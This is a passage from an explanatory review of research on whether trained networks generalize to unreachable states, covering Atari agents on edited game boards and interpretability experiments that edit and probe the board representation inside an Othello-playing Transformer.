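Pre-filling segments and moving the player produced the most striking failures. The agents mostly stood still and often lost without traveling along any segment. The controls for these two edits reached 77% and 90%, so a capable agent could have done much better. In one example, a single pre-filled segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the level.

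The network's value estimates were also wrong outside ordinary play. In the ordinary game, the errors were small and centered on zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated the value, even from positions where the agent then stood still. The overestimates were largest in the conditions with the lowest rewards.

The researchers produced off-policy states by forcing 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game, or by having the agent take over from a human player or another trained agent. In the games they plotted, episodes were shorter and overestimates larger when the game started in an edited state than after any of these interruptions. Testing only off-policy states would have made the agents look more capable than they were.

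Witty and colleagues also compared the activations in the network's last layer with those from training. The edits with the worst results produced activations far from any seen in training, which suggests that the network was not simply confusing an edited board with a familiar one. The comparison doesn't show whether the network represented the board incorrectly or represented it correctly but had no learned response to it. The researchers didn't use probes, which could have helped separate these possibilities.

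The results are strong evidence against the agent following a general rule such as "head for unfilled segments and avoid enemies". They are compatible with both a lookup table and local rules that depend on details of the usual opening.

### Why more varied training helps

Witty and colleagues then tried to train agents that would generalize better, and starting each training game with 50 random actions helped most. Agents trained this way earned almost twice the reward of ordinary agents on all five edits. When an enemy was shifted, they did almost as well as agents trained on shifted enemies. Yet the edited openings were just as unreachable for them as for ordinary agents, because no sequence of random actions leads to one.

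Shrinking the network also improved generalization somewhat. Longer training raised reward in the ordinary game but made generalization slightly worse.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) offer a theory in *Bad Habits* that could explain why longer training hurts. As an agent settles on a policy, it repeats the same paths, and incidental features of those paths start to predict the right move. They call this *policy confounding*. In one example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. At first it needs to remember the signal. But if it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location reveals the color and it can forget the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed trained agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

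The ice forced the agents into off-policy states, not unreachable ones, because an agent could have crossed between the paths in the original maze. But a similar shortcut was available in Amidar. The game is deterministic, so an agent with a settled policy sees nearly the same sequence of screens every time and can learn where to turn at each point without checking which segments are unfilled. Random opening actions make this shortcut less reliable. Witty and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five other studies that found evidence of policy confounding.

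*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) tested agents separately on reachable and unreachable states. The agents moved through a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. No action moves a doorway, so a grid with doorways in new places is unreachable. The researchers trained agents from 40 starting states and varied how long the agents kept exploring. Longer exploration barely changed performance on the training starts, but it improved performance on new starts, both reachable and unreachable.

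Exploration could have taken the agent through the reachable starting states, which explains its improvement on them. The agent likely improved on unreachable starts for the reason the cross-shaped grid illustrated earlier. An agent trained on many paths is less likely to keep using a shortcut that works on only a few, such as relying on background color. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, in which engineers add altered copies of training examples so that a network learns which differences to ignore.

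More exploration does not always help, though. A Q-network learns by moving its estimate toward a target,

r + γ max q̂(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If an exploring agent passes through s′ only once and leaves by a random action, its estimate for s′ will be poor and the target will be wrong. The network may then learn new shortcuts in order to fit the wrong targets. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, added random moves to an agent's training data in the four-room grid. Performance on unseen grids improved slightly, but the errors in the value estimates grew.

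Their solution, Explore-Go, resembles the random openings in Amidar. Each training episode begins with an exploration phase of random length. The main agent doesn't learn from that phase and plays normally from wherever it ends. Because the agent follows its own policy from each new starting point, its estimates there become more accurate. On 200 unreachable test tasks, agents trained with Explore-Go did better than agents that had explored more of the grid but had less accurate estimates. Both the range of states an agent trains on and the accuracy of its estimates seem to matter.

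### Altered Atari games since 2018

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered 17 Atari games by overwriting values in each game's memory. Every type of agent they tested did worse overall on the altered versions.

Their control differed from the one in the Amidar study. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier, and had roughly 130 people practice one of 15 games and then play both the original and an altered version. People scored higher on the altered version of 13 games, slightly lower on one, and clearly lower only on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Of the agents that learned from screen images, IMPALA held up best, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. The human scores show that most of the altered games were not harder for someone who understood them. They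 don't show how well the same kind of network could have done with suitable training, because people also bring knowledge from outside the game.

During training, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agents' previous action. This kept the agents from replaying one fixed sequence, so a perfectly predictable game can't be the only cause of such failures.

In Pong, researchers could identify the shortcut. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height closely predicts the ball's height. Agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, and their performance dropped when the researchers hid the opponent or changed its behavior. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent had seemed to be tracking the ball properly.

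Only some of these tests involve unreachable states. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels changes only the state. Stopping the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, also changes the transition rule, and changing an object's color changes only what the agent sees. Witty and colleagues treat a changed transition rule as a different problem because the best policy may also change. The overall drop is therefore not a measure of extrapolation.

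Some of the agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images. Color changes had little effect on them, and one type, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to gameplay still caused large drops, so misreading the screen is only part of the problem.

The most recent results come from Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, who rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in code that experimenters can edit directly. They trained agents on 15 of the games with PPO, a standard learning method, and tested them on altered versions without further training. The agents lost performance on most of the alterations, including simplifications. The researchers measured this as

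change = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|,

where S is the agent's score, R is the score from random play, and the subscripts refer to the modified and original games. A result of −1 means that an agent that used to beat random play no longer does. Subtracting the random score adjusts for how easily points come in each version, but not for how many points a good player could earn. The control in the Amidar study addressed that directly.

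Amidar is among the rebuilt games, but it has no modifications yet. The closest equivalent to a pre-filled board is a version of Alien that starts with most of the eggs already eaten, but Alien was not one of the 15 test games. The newer evidence covers far more games and learning methods than the 2018 study and supports the finding that agents are brittle, but it is less specific about unreachable states.

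These results apply to agents that learn a single game from scratch, and other designs can do better. *PoE-World* (2025) builds a world model out of small programs and uses it to plan moves. The researchers tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, one of the hardest Atari games, and on a version with the objects rearranged. It was the only method they tested that scored above zero on both. However, they had adjusted the object-detection software by hand to make it reliable on this game.

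### Whether the agent had any reason to learn

One objection to all these tests is that an agent gains nothing by preparing for states it can never enter. Weltevrede and colleagues explain that if an agent trains and plays in a single environment and already acts optimally in every state it visits, learning to act well in other states is wasted effort and may use up capacity the network needs. Similarly, Suau and colleagues prove that a representation sufficient for the states a policy visits never needs more variables than one sufficient for all states, and sometimes needs fewer. On this view, the agent that stood still in Amidar had learned everything its training rewarded.

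Agents that explicitly learn to predict the game may not need a reliable model either. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, studied five agents that learn partly by practicing inside their own predictions. Four played Pong well, scoring between 17.7 and 20.8 on a scale from −21 to 21. The researchers then froze each agent's predictive model and trained a new policy entirely inside it. The new policies from those four models scored between −21 and −9.6 in the real game. In the frozen models, the ball sometimes disappeared or changed direction for no reason.

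Lu and colleagues suggest that the model only had to be accurate near the agent's current way of playing, because new experience from the real game kept correcting it. To test this, they froze the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. Two agents clearly got worse and a third showed a weaker effect, but one did not get worse and the last gave mixed results, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

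The objection may well explain why the agents failed, but a high score still doesn't show that an agent understands the game. If training doesn't encourage an agent to learn the general rules, a high score in the training game is poor evidence that it learned them. Witty and colleagues define generalization as a capability of the trained agent, whether or not its training encouraged that capability.

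An agent that had learned to seek unfilled segments and avoid enemies could also handle an unreachable state, such as a pre-filled board, without extra training. The agents with random openings had no more to gain from the edited boards than the ordinary agents did, but they scored almost twice as high on them.

The objection is stronger against the broader conclusion that deep Q-networks cannot learn to play from such positions. A particular combination of network and training experience failed, but the control agents earned at least 74% of the baseline on four of the five edits, so this kind of network can play those boards if it trains on them.

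## Othello boards edited inside a network

The Amidar agents may have represented the edited boards incorrectly, or they may have represented them correctly but had no learned response. Li and colleagues largely avoided this ambiguity in their Othello experiment. They wrote an altered board into a network's activations, used a probe to confirm the change, and checked whether the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

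Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the center, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square, and the move is legal only if it captures at least one opposing disc. The new disc captures every unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another of the player's discs, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Captured discs change color. A player who has no legal move passes.

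Li and colleagues name each square by a letter for its row and a number for its column. Suppose Black opens at E3. The white disc on E4 lies between E3 and Black's disc on E5, so it turns black. Black now has discs on D4, E3, E4 and E5, and White has one on D5. White can reply at D3, F3 or F5, because each move encloses one black disc between the new disc and the one on D5.

The network is a Transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. It trains on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4" and learns to predict the next one. Nothing in its input indicates that the squares form a grid, that there are two players, or that discs change color. A single move can recolor discs far away, so it is hard to predict which moves are legal from the last few moves alone.

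The main network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. The two training sets differ in size and style of play, and either or both could explain the gap.

In the memorization check described earlier, the researchers withheld every game that opened at C5, a quarter of the game tree, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. A stored list of games can't explain this. A table of whole boards might, but to use it the network would have to work out the board from the moves.

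### Reading the board from the activations

At each move in the list, every layer of the network produces a vector of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from this vector whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which scores each answer with a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A probe with a small hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer.

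A powerful probe could in principle read the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and it got about 26% of squares wrong. So the trained network, not the probe, does most of the computation. The edits test whether the network uses the board to choose moves, which the probe's accuracy doesn't show.

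### Changing one disc

Each edit takes five steps.

1. The researchers give the network an ordinary list of moves that leads to some board B. They choose a square and define a target board B′ that differs from B only on that square.
2. They run the network as far as a chosen middle layer and take the activation vector x at the last move in the list.
3. They adjust x by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each bring the probe's reading closer to B′:

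   x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L is the penalty for its disagreement with B′, and α sets the step size.
4. They let the network compute the next layer from the adjusted vector, then repeat the adjustment at each layer through the last.
5. They compare the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on B′.

Step 4 is necessary because each layer also draws on the activations at earlier moves. The researchers do not edit those activations, so they still lead to the original board. In one example, the researchers recolored the disc on C4, and one layer later the probe read the original color again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the new color persisted. The starting layer also matters because the earliest layers do not yet contain a reliable board, and an edit near the end leaves too few layers to work out the new legal moves.

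Suppose an experimenter recolors E4 from black to white after Black opens at E3. White can no longer legally reply at F3. C4, E2 and E6 become legal, and D3 and F5 remain so. A network that relies on the edited board should predict these five moves, even though its input still lists only the move E3.

### Boards that no game produces

This edited board is also unreachable. It has three black discs and two white, but a board with five discs can only arise after Black's first move, which always leaves four black and one white.

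Li and colleagues tested 1,000 reachable boards and 1,000 unreachable ones. They included the unreachable boards because the network might encode only the sequence of moves, which the probe then translates into a board. If so, editing the activations until the probe outputs a different reachable board might produce the encoding of another game that leads to that board. The network would then predict the moves it had learned for that game, and the edit would seem to have worked. But no game leads to an unreachable board, so this explanation fails for those boards.

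The paper doesn't explain how the researchers built the unreachable boards. The most concrete description is in first author Kenneth Li's article for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, which gives the example of a board with two disconnected blocks of discs. Such a board is unreachable because every new disc has to touch an opposing disc, at least diagonally, so the discs in a real game always form a single block.

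The example with disconnected blocks is hard to reconcile with the edits. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that the original test only changed the color of discs. Recoloring a disc leaves the same squares occupied, so it can't split one block into two. The disconnected blocks may therefore not be typical of the 1,000 boards. If most of the boards were one recolored disc away from an ordinary board, as in the E4 example, they were impossible but not very strange.

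### Counting the errors

For a board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues compared the N squares that the network rated most probable with the N legal ones. Their error score was the number of illegal moves on the network's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Both lists have the same length, so each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. If the network listed F3 instead of C4 in the example above, its score would be 2.

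The average error was 0.12 on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without edits to the activations, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59 when the predictions were scored against the same edited boards. This baseline is needed because an edit changed the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average, so a network unaffected by the edit would still get many moves right.

Halving the scores gives about 60 wrong moves across the 1,000 reachable boards and 30 across the 1,000 unreachable ones. At least 940 reachable boards and 970 unreachable ones therefore had no wrong moves. This is strong evidence that the edited activations control the predictions, even when no game could have produced the board.

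The score is lenient in that N comes from the rules, so the network never has to determine how many moves are legal. When five moves are legal, the network could rank those five first, give an illegal sixth move almost the same probability, and still get a perfect score. Moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so an ideal network would give each legal move a probability of 1/N and every other square zero.

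An earlier version of the paper used a score somewhat more sensitive to this. It counted every square with a probability above 1/(2N) as a predicted move, so the network's list could be too long or too short. The edits still removed about nine-tenths of the errors, reducing the average from 2.23 to 0.22 on reachable boards and from 1.76 to 0.18 on unreachable ones.

Both versions give a slightly lower error on the unreachable boards, but the two sets of boards may differ in how many discs they have, how many moves are legal, or how many moves the edit affects. The errors without the edit were also lower on the unreachable set. This accounts for the whole gap in the earlier version, where about 10% of the original error remained on each set, but not in the later version, where 4% remained on the reachable boards and 2% on the unreachable ones. The cause is unknown without a comparison on matched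 boards. The results show no sign that the unreachable boards were harder for the network, but they are poor evidence that it handles them better.

The averages also don't show which discs affect a given prediction, so Li and colleagues recolored the discs one at a time and recorded how much the probability of a chosen move fell. In the examples they show for the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal, meaning the enclosed discs and the player's own disc at the far end of the line. If a move captured discs along several lines, changing one line often had little effect, which is consistent with the rules, since any remaining line keeps the move legal.

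### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same disc switches categories every turn. The probes' failure had earlier suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

The original linear probes failed because a disc's color is the product of two quantities, which a weighted sum of them can't equal. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's color is m × t. A linear probe for color therefore fails even when m and t are each easy to read, but a linear probe for m doesn't have this problem. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes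 for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, compared with 75% for probes for black, white and empty. On a network with random weights, the first set of probes never exceeded 37%.

This made a much simpler edit possible. Each category for each square corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, the researchers add the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This edit is also much less likely than gradient descent to produce peculiar activations that merely happen to satisfy the probe, because it uses the same direction on every board instead of searching for a new change each time.

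Nanda and colleagues used the top-N score, again on sets of 1,000 cases. They also tested erasing a disc.

| Edit | Average error with the edit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recolor a disc by gradient descent, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Recolor a disc by gradient descent, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Recolor a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
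| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Add directions after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.11 | 1.99 |

The result for erased discs is especially informative because the edited board contradicts the list of moves. In a real game, a square never becomes empty again after a player has used it. Erasing a disc also leaves a number of discs that doesn't match whose turn it is, which can happen in a real game only if a player has passed. Many of these boards are probably unreachable, although the study doesn't separate them from the reachable ones. The network made about one wrong move per hundred boards.

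Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tried larger changes on a similar network. Adding a direction at a single layer, with some tuning of its strength, was often enough to make them, even when the change placed a disc on an empty square. Baldwin also noted that after Nanda's first edits, moves that had become legal received much lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along, a weakness that a top-N score can hide.

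Some edits also changed squares other than their targets. In one of Baldwin's examples, recoloring the corner disc on A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged. But the directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so B2 also changed color, and the network gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal on the intended board. This was correct for the board that the network's activations now represented. Some of the errors in these tests may therefore come from imprecise edits rather than a failure to apply the rules.

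Baldwin avoided such overlaps by replacing the whole board at once. Baldwin ran the probe's calculation in reverse to produce a full set of activations for a chosen board, then overwrote the network's own activations at one layer with them. In roughly 28,000 trials, the network received the moves of one game and the board of another. Errors were smallest when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5. When it came earlier, the board mostly reverted to the one implied by the moves. These boards came from real games, so the trials don't test unreachable states, but they show that the board represented in the middle layers can override almost everything the move list implies.

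### A board or a list of legal moves

*Large language models learn to represent the world*, a post about the original study, raises a different objection. The network might compute the legal moves without representing the board, and the probe might guess the board from those moves, which reveal a good deal about it. An edit that makes the probe read a new board would then change only the list of legal moves inside the network, and the correct predictions would follow from that list. This objection also applies to unreachable boards, since they have legal moves too.

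Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly and the first layer at which the network's top N moves were all legal. In the first half of the game, the board usually came first, so the probe could not have been reading it from a finished list of legal moves. Such a list also contains too little information to recover the board. In Baldwin's A1 example, the same moves are legal whichever color the corner disc is.

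The objection is stronger late in the game. From about move 30, the right moves increasingly appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and the probes became less accurate. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler calculations may be enough then, and note that an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. This fits the claim that the network relies on many local rules. But edits after move 30 changed the predictions almost as reliably as earlier edits did, so the board still influenced the output even where the network may not have needed all of it.

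### Other networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu reached similar conclusions in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). Their linear probes for "mine" and "yours" classified up to 99.5% of squares correctly, and their edits changed the network's predictions, though only at certain layers and game lengths. Even single-layer networks played fairly well and contained linear information about the board, so much of the board must be easy to estimate in a few steps of computation. This is a reason to give the edits more weight than probe accuracy.

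The most extensive replication is Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, the models' illegal-move rates were below 0.1%, and different models had similar internal features for the board. The models made more errors when they had to predict two moves ahead. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks that learn more than one world model, describes this work as a strong replication across architectures.

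These results make it unlikely that the board representation is specific to one network or design. They are less informative about unreachable boards, because two models can represent reachable boards similarly and still differ on unreachable ones. In the same way, two models of the a's and b's can agree on every legal string and disagree after "abaa".

### The step that the edit skips

To predict a move in an ordinary game, the network has to work out the board from the list of moves and then work out which moves are legal. The edit replaces the result of the first step, so the experiment tests only the second. The Gradient article illustrates this with a crow that listens to Othello games through a window and keeps track of the board with two kinds of birdseed. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This shows that the crow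 uses the seeds to choose its moves, but not how well it arranges them.

The gap matters because Othello's transition rule determines both which moves are legal on a board and how the board changes after a move. A network could correctly identify the legal moves on every unreachable board without having learned a general rule for how moves change the board. Each test also ends after one prediction, so it doesn't check whether the network would capture the right discs if play continued from the impossible board.

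There is also reason to doubt that the network computes the board by applying the rules one move at a time, as a person following a game would. Nanda and colleagues point out that a Transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a full game, and this one has eight. It must instead combine many moves in parallel, using a method that happens to give the right board for nearly all positions in ordinary games.

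The Amidar agents had to interpret an altered screen before they could respond to it, while the Othello researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board directly. The Othello network had also trained on millions of random games, which cover far more states than an agent sees by repeating its own route. Its success therefore does not contradict the agents' failure. The edited activations may not resemble any that the network would produce on its own.

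A few edits do change the first calculation. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move captured. When they removed this signal for one captured disc, the predictions shifted toward the moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its color. This clearly reduced the average error, from 1.69 to 0.49, but the remaining error is several times larger than for edits to the board itself.

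Baldwin intervened even earlier, after the first layer. A separate probe could read whose turn it was, and Baldwin reversed this signal. The later layers rebuilt the board with the ownership of most pieces reversed, but got some squares wrong. In Baldwin's example, the network gave high probabilities to almost exactly the right moves for the other player, along with two illegal ones.

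## Whether local rules can pass the edited-board test

When experimenters wrote an impossible board into the Othello network's activations, the network nearly always predicted moves that were legal on that board. A general rule about capturing discs would produce those moves, but so would a list of small patterns, each covering part of one line of squares. Othello is simple enough that we can count all of these patterns.

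### Counting the patterns

A move is legal if the square is empty and, in at least one direction, the next squares hold one or more opposing discs and then one of the player's own. Each way to satisfy this condition is a pattern, such as "A1 is empty, A2 and A3 are theirs, and A4 is mine".

In a row of eight squares, a player capturing to the right from the leftmost square can capture between one and six discs, so there are six patterns. From the next square there are five, and the number falls to one at the sixth square. That makes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 patterns, and captures to the left add another 21. In general, a line of n squares has (n − 1)(n − 2) patterns.

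| Lines | Patterns per line | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rows | 42 | 336 |
| 8 columns | 42 | 336 |
| Diagonals: 2 of eight squares, and 4 each of seven, six, five, four and three | 42, 30, 20, 12, 6 and 2 | 364 |
| All lines | | 1,036 |

In 76 of these patterns, the empty square is one of the four in the center. Those patterns never occur in a real game, because the center starts full. The other 960 cover every move in the network's vocabulary.

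A program that compares a board with this list and reports every square with a match finds exactly the legal moves on any 8-by-8 board, because the list is the rule written out case by case. This includes boards that can't be reached in play, since no pattern involves more than eight squares or refers to earlier moves. A table of whole boards would need up to 3⁶⁴ entries, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, because each square can be black, white or empty.

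The legality of a single move depends only on the lines through its square, which contain at most 28 squares, and one matching pattern is enough to make the move legal. Freeborn writes that a move's legality depends on the configuration of discs across the entire board, but that is true of the full set of legal moves.

### An impossible board made of ordinary patterns

The earlier example began with Black's opening at E3 and then changed the disc on E4 from black to white. This left a board that no game produces, with black discs on D4, E3 and E5, white discs on D5 and E4, and White to move.

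A table of whole boards has no entry for the edited board. If the table falls back on the most similar stored board, it may well use the unedited one and list D3, F3 and F5 as the legal moves. That list includes an illegal move, F3, and omits three legal ones.

The pattern list gives the right answer. F3 no longer matches because its pattern requires a black disc on E4. Five other squares do match, and each of their patterns also occurs within the first few moves of a legal game.

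| Legal move for White | Matching pattern | A legal opening that produces the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | D4 black, D5 white | E3 |
| F5 | E5 black, D5 white | E3 |
| C4 | D4 black, E4 white | C5 |
| E6 | E5 black, E4 white | C5 |
| E2 | E3 black, E4 white | E3, F3, C5 |

A network could therefore learn all five patterns from ordinary games and combine them correctly on a board it could never have seen. The edited-board test rules out a table of whole boards, but it can't distinguish the general rule from a complete list of patterns, because the two agree on every board.

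The test can still expose an incomplete list of local rules. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and on simplified variants. In one variant, a player still has to enclose an opposing disc, but enclosed discs keep their color. Every game fills in the same checkerboard, so each square only ever holds one color and a network can ignore the colors of the discs. It only has to check that an empty square is one of the player's squares on the checkerboard and that the next two squares in some direction along its row or column are occupied. This shortcut works on every reachable board but can fail once an experimenter recolors a disc.

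The researchers scored each edit from −1, if the prediction matched the unedited board, to +1, if it matched the edited one. In standard Othello, three editing methods scored between 0.81 and 0.83, and all three worked on both reachable and unreachable boards. In the checkerboard variant, the same methods scored between −0.97 and −0.93, so the edits barely changed the predictions. Probes had identified every disc's color correctly in this variant, which was easy because a disc's square determines its color.

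The failure may have occurred because the network used a shortcut that ignores color, or because it had no separate representation of color for the edit to change. In either case, unreachability alone does not explain the failure, because edits to unreachable boards in another variant without captures scored 0.86 when the researchers fitted the editing method to a single point in the game.

### Evidence from individual neurons

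*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by participants in a research training program, found evidence of a list of local rules inside the network. Some of these rules help the network work out the state of the board. For example, one marks B4 as empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the move list. Other rules detect the patterns that make a move legal.

The participants treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and compared when it was on with which patterns were present across 60,000 boards. They scored the match with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed patterns and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They found 610 neurons that detected a group of patterns with an F1 above 0.99. In three of the later layers, neurons that met this threshold and dealt with a single move covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. When the participants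 lowered the threshold to 0.9 and also counted neurons that dealt with more than one move, coverage rose to 90.6%.

The participants also switched these neurons off. In the middle layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons normally make legal moves less likely. They suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in training.

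Some neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are more often legal late in the game. The report's best guess is that the network is a collection of independent heuristics, but it does not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside them.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the output of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

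Four questions may be too few for some neurons, because a pattern that captures three or more discs involves at least five squares, and 440 of the 1,036 patterns are that long. So some of the neurons that the trees explained poorly may also follow simple rules.

To test individual patterns, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns for each playable square, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern, the target. Then they compared positions where only the target made the move legal with positions where only the other pattern did. The results below are for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area.

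| Effect on the move's probability | Target pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The difference is good evidence that these neurons detect particular patterns. But with those neurons switched off, the move still kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the target cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also predicts moves in ways their method misses.

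### What the local rules leave unexplained

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes its rule hard to identify. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, addressed this by splitting the computation of a six-layer network for 6-by-6 Othello into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Simple rules described 58.1% of the features almost perfectly in the first layer and 1.8% in the last.

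This result is hard to explain if the network is only a list of simple patterns, especially since the last layer is closest to the predicted move. Zhang attributes much of the gap to the hand-written game properties available for stating rules, which were inadequate for 13–20% of the features. The results aren't directly comparable with those of Singh and colleagues, who studied a different network and used a much looser standard.

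Another challenge to the local-rules account is that the network does not seem to work out the board with a collection of if-then rules. Singh and colleagues cite work by Jim Maar, who found that the network carries each disc's color forward from earlier moves, roughly averaging the earlier colors with more weight on recent moves and on moves that captured the disc.

Maar also identified neurons that seemed to recolor captured discs under specific conditions. If those neurons were responsible for the recoloring, they should still have recolored the right discs when Maar switched off all the others in their layer. In most layers, they did no better than when every neuron was off. Maar considers this only mild evidence against the local-rules account, because the experiment tested one narrow kind of rule. The result is also compatible with the evidence for pattern detectors, which act after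 the network has computed the board state.

A complete list of patterns, applied to the correct board, would give illegal moves no probability. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured how much probability the Othello network gives them. The amount was small early in the game but rose to 7.1% at move 58. The network may lack some patterns, or it may apply them to a slightly wrong board, since the probes that read the board also become less accurate late in the game.

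There is strong evidence that the network relies heavily on detectors for local patterns to choose legal moves, but weaker evidence that it consists only of such detectors.

### Whether a complete list is a world model

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, argues that the Othello network's heuristics are not a world model. She expects a world model to influence what the system does, and also to be abstract and efficient to use. Her example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that makes it easy to work out where the planets will be. She compares the network's heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to reproduce the planets' movements. The epicycles gave mostly accurate predictions but were not a compact account of how the planets move.

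Mitchell accepts that the network represents the board and uses it to predict moves. She objects that the rules seem specific to this version of Othello, so the network couldn't easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board. She suggests that people form more abstract models partly because their memory is limited. Memory is a weak constraint on the Othello network, which has 25 million parameters. The full list of patterns fits in about 1,550 bytes, because twelve bits are enough to specify each pattern's square, direction and length.

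A fine-tuning experiment supports her doubts about abstraction. Vafa and colleagues trained sequence models on Othello, then fine-tuned them to output the board. Even when the output board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the true board. The models had recovered enough of the board to find the legal moves, but not always the whole board.

They also trained the models on new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A Transformer that had learned Othello was no more consistent across move lists that lead to the same board than an untrained one (0.703 against 0.708), and it was worse at giving different answers for different boards (0.624 against 0.843). However, fine-tuning measures what a network easily learns next, and a network could use a good representation of the board to predict moves without relying on it for a new task.

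The case for calling the system a world model starts from Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a simple, usable representation of the state but doesn't require the rules that act on it to be compact. Singh and colleagues found evidence that this representation is unified. They removed the directions their probes used to read each square at layer 5 and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three categories, so the layer held no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read.

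The representation is also somewhat abstract. *MetaOthello* trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a version that scrambled the names of the squares. The directions that encoded the board in the two games looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had learned essentially the same board structure under both sets of names. But it had trained on 20 million games of each version, so the result doesn't show that it could apply the rules to an unfamiliar board.

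Defenders can also question whether a list and a rule really differ in a Transformer. A commenter on the 2024 report pointed out that even a network with a general capturing rule would have to check it separately at each square, because it evaluates all the squares at once. Storing the conditions for each square may take no more resources than repeating a shared procedure 60 times.

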